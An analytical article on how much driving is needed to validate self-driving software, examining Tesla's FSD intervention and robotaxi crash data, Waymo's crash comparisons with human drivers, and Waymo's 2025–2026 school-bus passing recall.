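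Musk's other shortcut was to send cars with each new model to a list of several thousand difficult intersections in the United States. He reasoned that every model does well on a clearly marked road with no intersection, so driving there reveals little. This can save a lot of driving. If a model failed on one in 100 passes through these intersections and its successor on one in 120, Tesla would need about 52,000 passes per version to detect the improvement, or about 17 at each of 3,000 intersections.

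The list contains only difficulties Tesla already knows about, so testing on it won't reveal a new fault on an easy road. If Tesla keeps retraining on failures from the same places, the software can also improve more there than elsewhere. To convert the results into a failure rate per mile, Tesla would need to know how often each kind of difficulty occurs in ordinary driving. Importance sampling, explained in a later section, depends on these frequencies.

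Tesla, like Waymo, uses simulation to judge interventions. Elluswamy said in 2026 that Tesla's simulators use neural networks to work out what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. However, a simulator trained on the same fleet's data as the driving software may get some of the same situations wrong, and the simulation would then not reveal those mistakes.

### How rare interventions were in 2024

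Independent measurements from 2024 don't match Musk's description. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* reported that drivers from AMCI, a firm that tests cars, covered more than 1,000 miles with versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 and intervened over 75 times, about once every 13 miles.

The same article cites a crowdsourced log in which Tesla owners record their own drives. Over more than 14,000 miles with version 12.5.1, they disengaged the software every 31 miles and reported a critical disengagement every 174 miles. In October 2024, Musk said that FSD would soon exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions. Fortune (2024) wrote that the only semi-reliable independent data suggested about 125 miles.

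Neither source is a random sample. AMCI chose the routes, and its professional drivers were looking for faults. The owners are volunteers who decide what counts as critical. Still, 75 interventions are enough to estimate an average to within about 25%, so chance can't explain a gap between 13 miles and thousands of miles. Even the critical disengagements that owners logged were more than ten times as frequent as Musk's figure implies.

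This matters for his claim about testing because, at 174 miles per critical disengagement, detecting a 20% improvement would take about 90,000 miles per version. The 300 test drivers in the earlier example would drive that distance in a day and a half. If the log was roughly right and Tesla was choosing models by critical disengagements, testing should not have been slower than training.

Tesla may have been counting something rarer, such as interventions that prevented a crash. It may also have had better models in its laboratory than on the road, as Musk said in April. Or he may have exaggerated. Outsiders can't tell, because Tesla doesn't publish its intervention data.

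Crowdsourced data provide one check on Tesla's own comparisons. The company had promised that the next version, 13, would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. Electrek later found that it went 489 miles in the crowdsourced log, against 183 for version 12.5, or 2.7 times as far. The version 13 figure came from almost 16,000 miles of driving, which included only about 33 necessary interventions. A fivefold gain would have produced about 17 over the same distance, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck.

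The volunteers' data may still have been misleading. The average for version 12.5 included builds from before Tesla moved motorway driving to the neural network, which made the latest improvement look larger than it was (Fortune, 2025). The newest software also ran only on cars with newer computers. By July 2025, the log showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles with the latest version, down from the earlier 489 (Fortune, 2025). The software may have got worse, or different people may have driven it on different roads.

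Musk shared the log's figures approvingly, and Electrek took this as a sign that Tesla's internal numbers were similar. That seems to give the log's figures too much credit, since Musk had an obvious reason to share flattering numbers, accurate or not.

### Miles, safe exposure and labels

Tesla has plenty of miles overall. Its customers had driven about 1.3 billion miles with FSD by May 2024 and were approaching 10 billion in April 2026, an average of about 12 million miles a day between those dates. At that rate, they would drive the 10.4 million miles needed to compare a version that averages 10,000 miles per intervention with one that averages 12,000 in less than a day.

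However, like Waymo's driverless miles, most of those miles come only after Tesla decides to release a version. Until then, Tesla has only test drivers, employees and shadow mode. The scarce resource at this stage is safe exposure, meaning driving in which unproven software can control a car without putting people at unacceptable risk.

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2026, an investor asked why, if safety validation was still the main bottleneck, Tesla didn't put thousands of robotaxis on the road to collect the evidence sooner. Elluswamy answered that Tesla was enlarging its test fleet and also using data from customers' cars so that it could expand safely (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

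A stronger reason follows from the formula, by which detecting a 20% gain takes about 950 failures across the two versions. That is tolerable when the failures are interventions by alert drivers, but if they are crashes of driverless cars, the test causes about 950 crashes, and a larger fleet only makes them happen sooner. Musk made a similar point in a July 2026 call that AllMind transcribed: "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news".

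Deaths are too rare to use for this comparison. Even if the customers supervising the cars never prevented a death, detecting a 20% improvement in the human death rate would take about 48 billion miles per version, or 11 years of driving at 12 million miles a day.

Reliable labels are scarce too. Suppose a driver takes over every 100 miles, but only one takeover in 100 prevents something serious. Tesla needs to pick out the serious ones. An automatic classifier that wrongly labels just 1% of the harmless takeovers as serious would double the number counted as serious. A real 20% gain in miles between serious interventions, from 10,000 to 12,000, would look like a 9% gain. Detecting it would take almost 11 million miles per version instead of 5.2 million.

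More driving can make up for errors like these if they affect both versions equally. If the new version drives in a style that makes people more nervous, or that the classifier handles badly, the comparison is biased and extra miles won't correct it. This bias is probably a more serious problem for Tesla than a lack of miles, at least while customers supervise the software.

### Mobileye's argument about the tail

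Rare events also make training harder. If one mile in 10,000 is useful, 12 million miles a day provide only about 1,200 useful ones. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that the difficulty grows much faster than the rarity of the events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write for Mobileye, which sells competing self-driving technology, and their article ends by directing readers to a Mobileye product that is supposed to avoid the problem. However, their mathematics is explicit enough to judge separately from that commercial interest.

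The model is a small neural network that learns from recorded examples. Most examples show common situations where more than one action is correct, such as changing lanes or staying put, but each example records only one choice. Even after the network has learned how often drivers make each choice, every new example nudges it towards the one recorded. These nudges average zero, but their sum drifts like a random walk. After T examples, the accumulated noise in what the network learns about any one rare situation is about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions.

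A rare situation with probability p appears about pT times and pushes the network in a consistent direction each time. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network needs a ratio of at least about one to learn the situation reliably, which requires T ≈ 1/(dp²). A situation ten times rarer takes 100 times as many examples.

The long tail makes this worse. Suppose the frequency of each rare situation is proportional to 1/rank², so that the tenth most common is 100 times rarer than the first. The network then has to learn twice as many situations to halve the total probability of those it hasn't learned. The rarest of these are four times rarer than before, so training takes 16 times as many examples. If the exponent is 1.25 instead of 2, the tail is heavier and training takes 1,024 times as many.

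If real systems behaved like this, Tesla's bottleneck could move back to training, because learning from a situation that is ten times rarer would take 100 times as many examples, while testing for failures that are ten times rarer takes only ten times as many miles.

The result assumes that the network sees situations as often as they occur on the road, but Tesla's cars select unusual moments, so those moments are far more common in the training data than in traffic. A developer can do this without knowing how often they occur, although it still has to find examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also analyse a network with a single hidden layer, and their suggestion that larger networks do even worse is a conjecture. They make a good case against simply collecting more ordinary driving data, but a weaker one against the selective collection Tesla describes.

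### The record to December 2026

In April 2026, Musk still called "rigorous validation" the limiting factor, but he was now talking about expanding Tesla's robotaxi service to more cities, rather than choosing the better of two models as in 2024. Later in the same call, he described other limits. He said that much of what limited wider deployment was convenience rather than safety. Cars got stuck at ambiguous traffic lights, and some drove round the block repeatedly because roadworks had closed a turning. He also wanted to wait for version 15 before deploying on a very large scale.

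FSD was then approaching 10 billion miles, more than the 8.8 billion Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a death rate to within 20%. Those miles can't be used that way here, because people supervised the driving and Tesla changed the software many times. Electrek objected that no mileage total shows when the software is ready to take full responsibility, and that Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal data it uses for comparison.

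Driverless miles are better evidence, but Tesla had few of them. On 22 July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", as Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported. Taking that at face value, the zero-failure bound is

3 / 380,000 ≈ 1 notable incident per 127,000 miles

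If "notable" meant a reported crash, this clean record would be consistent with crashing about four times as often as human drivers, who average one reported crash every 530,000 miles. Cars as safe as human drivers would have had about an even chance of the same record.

The bound also requires a definition of failure that doesn't depend on the results. *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that Tesla decides which incidents are notable. Elluswamy said the reported incidents all involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. Leaving such crashes out may be reasonable, but a fair comparison would also leave them out of the human crash rate.

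Companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and critics have used these reports to count crashes themselves. *More On Robotaxis* discusses nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, when Tesla still had a safety monitor in each car. The human benchmark is disputed. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one crash every 200,000 miles if the estimate includes unreported crashes. Tesla's crash rate is nine times the human rate under the first benchmark and 3.6 times under the second.

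The blog post also describes three of the nine as probably too minor for a human driver to report. Comparing the other six with the police-reported rate gives a factor of six. All these factors are too large to plausibly result from chance, so more miles wouldn't settle the argument. It depends on which crashes are comparable and whether the human average applies to Austin's streets, where the cars were driving.

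Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, and the first crashes without them appeared in May. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 such crashes through September in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or one every 83,000 miles. Electrek's figures up to February, which cover mostly monitored driving, were 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. The driverless record looks better, but with so few crashes the difference could easily be luck.

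Tesla's driverless cars seem to have had fewer crashes per mile in recent months, although Motorhead, a persistent critic of Tesla, concludes that crashes have risen faster than mileage. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. But they had covered only about 380,000 miles by late July and drove roughly another 1.6 million by the end of September. These 24 crashes are too few to be sure that the rate fell.

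Crash reports can be hard to interpret as evidence about the software. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Dallas in September 2026. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. The report classes this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. A human driver might never have reported hitting the pothole, but the passenger may have been hurt.

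Remote driving also makes the crash record harder to interpret. Motorhead found that a remote employee had been driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't continue. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in those crashes anyway. They aren't direct evidence of how well the software drives, but leaving them out would hide situations it couldn't handle.

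Reports on customers' cars can be even less informative. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three crashes in which federal records list one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems as engaged. Redactions in those records limit what the public can learn about the causes.

Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether the figure included supervised driving. It may or may not have, since the driverless total grew by about 18% a week between late July and the end of September and would have reached almost 9 million by the announcement if it had kept growing at that rate.

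Miles are scarce for this fleet. At one crash every 83,000 miles, detecting a 20% improvement would take about 43 million miles per version. Kothari cites a crowdsourced estimate of just over 1,300 robotaxis. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would need 11 months to test one version.

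## What Waymo's driverless miles show and do not show

Unlike Tesla, Waymo has data from hundreds of millions of miles with nobody in the driver's seat. As of late November 2026, its latest safety release covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer that injured anyone. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

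Chance can't explain differences this large, and only a very large error in the human benchmark would remove them. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths and about the software version the cars run now.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven little.

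Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet drives 75% of its miles downtown, a fair benchmark is 5. Waymo does the same calculation with small map cells. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

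NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. With this correction, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and claims that at least 841 people avoided an injury, which is the gap between the expected and actual numbers of injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% and the gap about 510. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

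The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles. Across the United States in 2022, the human rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

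Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts each crash once, even if it involved several vehicles, so it is too strict a benchmark for a robotaxi fleet. If the benchmark were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, Tesla's rate of nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles would be about 5.5 times the human rate instead of nine times.

The human rate includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. That makes sense for comparing Waymo with the traffic already on the road, but a car could beat this average without matching a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

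### Checks on the comparison

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the peer-reviewed study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

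The latest data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a much smaller reduction. Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are therefore front-to-rear. These include crashes in which the Waymo car is hit from behind, which a careful driver can do less to prevent.

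The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, researchers kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

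The IIHS results vary a lot between cities. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, though the sample was small. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that Californian police data omit many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. This may explain part of the San Francisco result, although Los Angeles, where the reduction was much larger, is also in California.

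Empty cars are another possible source of bias, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which uses data from California's utilities regulator.

This bias has a limit. Suppose that Waymo's cars were empty for half their miles and that crashes only injured people inside the car being counted. Empty driving would then halve the expected injury-crash rate, but Waymo's rate would still be 64% below that halved rate. But crashes also injure pedestrians and people in other cars, so the bias must be smaller. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

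### What three serious crashes can show

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a 94.8% reduction before rounding. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 (55/0.948), which leaves three for Waymo. The city results add up to the same total. San Francisco's 93.9% reduction corresponds to two crashes where human drivers would have had about 33, and Phoenix's 89.5% reduction to one where they would have had 9.5. The other three cities had none.

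Three observed crashes are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.62 to 8.77 over this distance, at 95% confidence. If the average were 8.77, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. If it were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. Dividing both by the 58 expected crashes gives the range for the reduction:

1 − 8.77/58 ≈ 85%, and 1 − 0.62/58 ≈ 99%

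The same calculation works for the more common outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Even the low end of the estimate for serious crashes is a very large improvement on human driving. But Waymo's rate is still uncertain by a factor of 14, from one serious crash every 31 million miles to one every 440 million. That is precise enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, but nearly useless for comparing two versions of its software.

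The intervals don't account for error in the human benchmark. Random error is small, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, but a systematic error could matter more. If the true human rate for serious crashes were half the figure Waymo uses, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 70% to 98%.

The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then. Two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

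The rise in Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes from 92% to 95% is weak evidence that its cars got safer. The 92% figure, which covered driving through December 2025, represented 35 fewer serious crashes and implies that three occurred. By June 2026, the cars had driven about 100 million more miles and the count was still three, so the reduction rose to 95%. But if the cars had continued to have serious crashes at the earlier rate, there would have been a 17% chance of having none in those additional miles.

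### Why deaths remain unresolved

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. That rate is only a rough benchmark because it is national, includes freeways, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

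Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test with no deaths would need. But crashes involving Waymo's cars have included deaths, so the company can't pass that test if it counts deaths regardless of fault, as it counts crashes in the rest of its comparison. Cars no safer than human drivers would have a 21% chance of one death or none over this distance.

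Counting a death that another driver caused may seem unfair. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 of Waymo's major crashes and attributed most to human error. In the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a driving mistake.

But a comparison that leaves out deaths caused by others must also leave them out of the human rate. If that halved the human rate, the failure-free test would need about 550 million miles. Someone would also have to decide who was at fault in each crash. Waymo doesn't publish its own view because it says fault is a legal question.

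Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in March, or about 208 million a year. At that pace, the fleet would need another 41 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles in RAND's estimate for measuring a death rate to within 20%, and 52 years to reach the 11 billion needed to show a 20% improvement with 80% power. But the fleet is growing quickly, and if its annual mileage doubled every year, it would reach 11 billion miles in a little over five years.

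A large improvement would take far less driving to demonstrate. If Waymo's cars really cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of 578 million miles that allows at most two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that they are safer. The current fleet would reach that total around the end of 2027. Measuring the death rate precisely or proving a small improvement would take the billions of miles that Kalra and Paddock estimated, but Waymo may not need to do either to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

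### Counting old miles for new software

All these calculations treat the 271 million miles as the record of one driver, although Waymo repeatedly changed the software over that distance and the cars moved into new cities and more difficult areas.

Waymo defends combining the miles by arguing that dividing them reduces statistical power. It also notes that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total, and that researchers have long combined data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems to estimate the technology's benefit.

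A better argument is that the results have been stable. In the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, close to today's 82%. Subtracting the December 2025 figures from the latest ones leaves about 64 injury crashes in roughly 100 million miles, or 0.64 per million, compared with 0.70 in the older total. The added miles include some earlier Atlanta driving that Waymo left out of that total, but there is no sign that expansion made the cars more dangerous. Waymo also described its performance in June as remaining strong.

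A stable average crash rate can still include a bad version that drove relatively few miles. Suppose a new version runs on the whole fleet for eight weeks and covers 32 million miles. Even if its serious-crash rate were four times the rate estimated from the pooled record, it would have a 24% chance of finishing without a serious crash. Injury crashes are a more sensitive measure. If the new version doubled their rate, the cars would have about 43 in those eight weeks instead of 22, and Waymo would notice, but only after people had been hurt.

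Small improvements are much harder to detect. Detecting a 20% improvement takes about 520 failures with the worse version, as in Tesla's case. If Waymo counted injury crashes as failures, each version would have to drive about 770 million miles, nearly four years of driving for the entire fleet. Waymo has enough miles to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, but it can't use injury crashes to choose between similar versions before releasing one.

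Insurers face this problem when they price coverage for software with little history. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the insured risk. It uses partial pooling, in which miles from earlier releases count towards the new estimate, but not fully.

The simplest version of the method gives each city's own record a weight, Z, between 0 and 1, and the average across cities the remaining weight:

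estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Jang uses 648 Waymo crashes of all severities, over about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, compared with an average of 5.59 across cities. Because Austin had only about 7 million miles, Jang gives its own rate a weight of 0.115 and the average the rest, which puts Austin's estimate at 6.1. Even Phoenix, which had the most miles, gets a weight of only 0.455, so more than half of its estimate comes from the average across cities.

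The fuller model adds effects for software versions and shares more information between similar cities. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, models with partial pooling did far better than one that gave every city the same rate. The abstract describes this as beating "no pooling", but the weaker model pooled all the cities completely. The result is evidence against applying a single average to every new city.

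Waymo's driverless miles are much weaker evidence about the safety of individual software versions. The federal crash reports identify the version but not how far it drove, and Waymo publishes mileage only by city. In Jang's model, the crash rate of the most common version is about 16 times that of Waymo's newest system, but the difference probably reflects how much each version drove rather than how safe it was.

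The forecasts for new cities have a similar problem. For Denver, the model predicts 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.9. The 0.98 figure is a third of the lowest rate among the four cities used to fit the model. The approach is sensible, but insurers would need mileage for each version before relying on its forecasts.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo approves each version through the release process described earlier and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works.

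This gives Waymo another reason to combine the miles. The same process approved each version, so a good record across many versions is evidence that the process usually approves safe software. The argument seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that the next version is safe, and a process can keep missing the same rare problem without much effect on the average. Waymo also revises its process, so the old record is only partly evidence about the current process.

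In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides evidence about deaths without waiting for more deaths, but only for the kinds of crash that human drivers have, not for new kinds that the software might cause.

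Waymo also compares its software's collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. This model is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver, but Waymo can't derive a crash rate from it because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

As a second safeguard, a separate system on the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a dangerous one. This system also uses AI, so it is probably harder to verify than the simple safety system that Zhao and colleagues had in mind.

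Waymo expands into new cities in stages. In July 2026, it said it was about to start driverless service in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, initially for employees only. It was also testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. The 271-million-mile comparison does not cover those four cities, or Houston, Dallas and Nashville, where the public can already ride.

### What Waymo chooses to publish

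Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the data comes from Waymo.

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts fairly easily, because its downloadable files list each crash's federal report number and the categories Waymo assigned it to. They have to rely more on Waymo's word for the mileage. But Waymo would have to overstate its miles by a factor of 5.6 to make an average injury record look like the published one, and an overstatement that large is hard to believe.

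Waymo also chooses which comparisons to show. In June 2025, it removed police-reported crashes from its main page, citing gaps in California's police data, but kept them in the downloadable data. Three months later, it announced that it would stop comparing crashes with any property damage, because new federal rules exempted some minor crashes from reporting and no human benchmark excludes the same crashes.

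Both reasons are sound, although the police-reported comparison had been less favourable to Waymo. In the study of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. At least one change has worked against Waymo. In October 2024, it began to count injuries of unknown severity that it found by reading crash reports, which added to its own total.

IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage. Its researchers had to read crash descriptions one by one to decide which were comparable with police-reported crashes, and they don't think this can continue as fleets grow.

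Better crash reporting would still leave out dangerous or disruptive driving that doesn't end in a crash. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, which adds miles to the record but no crashes. The same is true when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

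## Waymo and stopped school buses: a failure found after deployment

Every US state requires drivers in both directions on an ordinary two-lane road to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign that folds out from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta. They hit nobody, so the company's crash statistics continued to show about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

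### A fault that came with a software update

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were driving about two million more each week. With that much driving, the agency thought similar incidents were likely to have happened before.

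Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The cameras recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

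Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature of its software keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo says the fault appeared only with this release.

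Musk described the same problem at Tesla, where a change that improves one behaviour breaks another. Waymo had also driven its first 100 million miles before this release existed, so those miles could show little about how the new software would behave. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the incidents undermine any safety claim based on accumulated mileage. His argument goes too far for injury crashes, because their rate stayed stable across many releases, but he is right about behaviour that rarely ends in a crash.

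### Violations after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall that followed covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company gave its assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), they demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. The five violations are weak evidence that the updates had failed, because all five happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the updates. Some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

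A few days later, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, and it had not. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total, five more than in November. Allowing for holidays, this was about six school weeks after the fix. If the fix had changed nothing, about nine violations would be expected in that time at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, with a 12% chance of five or fewer. Violations were therefore continuing in Austin, but the count was too small to show whether the fix had made them rarer.

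Some violations seem to have had other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, which leaves at least seven of the first 19 Austin violations without that explanation. Koopman objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas Waymo described cars that yielded and then moved off too early.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one later violation in detail. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting, and a fifth followed the Waymo car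 past it. The November fix dealt with a different cause, so it would not have prevented this violation even if it had worked perfectly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Waymo's statement and NHTSA's finding about the timing can both be true if most of the incidents happened between November and March.

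### A low crash rate and a repeated fault

Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 25 million miles between mid-August and mid-November 2025. At its usual rate, it would have had about 17 injury crashes in that time. Suppose the cars also passed 25 school buses illegally, and that one illegal pass in 100 injures a child. That adds a quarter of an injury crash to the expected total. Even 250 illegal passes would add only 2.5, which is well within the normal variation of a count that averages 17.

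Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each situation, rather than just on average, and should stay out of situations where it isn't. A reader replied to one of his posts that cars that prevent many injuries overall might be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare cases.

A rough calculation gives the reader's argument some support. Suppose 200 Waymo cars in Austin each drive 50 miles per school day during the hours the district wanted them off the road. If human drivers replaced all 50,000 of those weekly miles, Waymo's figures imply about one extra injury crash every six or seven weeks. Over the same period, the Waymo cars would pass about ten buses illegally. Keeping them on the road would therefore cause fewer injuries unless about one in ten illegal passes hurt someone, although a car that hits a child on foot may do more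 harm than the average injury crash.

But Waymo had options besides carrying on and shutting down. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or keeping the cars away from bus stops, whose locations and times school districts publish. Either could have kept most of the benefit. In 2026, Waymo accepted a partial restriction for a different fault, limiting freeway driving while it investigated problems around construction zones. It began to lift the limits on 25 June after starting another software recall, according to its filing with NHTSA.

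### Counting encounters instead of miles

Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers around school buses. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they were perhaps ten times worse. The estimate compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars with roughly 7,000 by all the other cars in the area, or 12 per 100 cars against about one. However, a robotaxi that drives all day meets many more buses than a car used for commuting. If it met ten times as many, the two rates of violations per bus encountered would be about the same.

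The relevant measure of exposure is how often Waymo's vehicles encounter stopped school buses. In December 2025, NHTSA used *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to ask Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle had had. The next month, Waymo's chief safety officer gave a rough public figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, quoted in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

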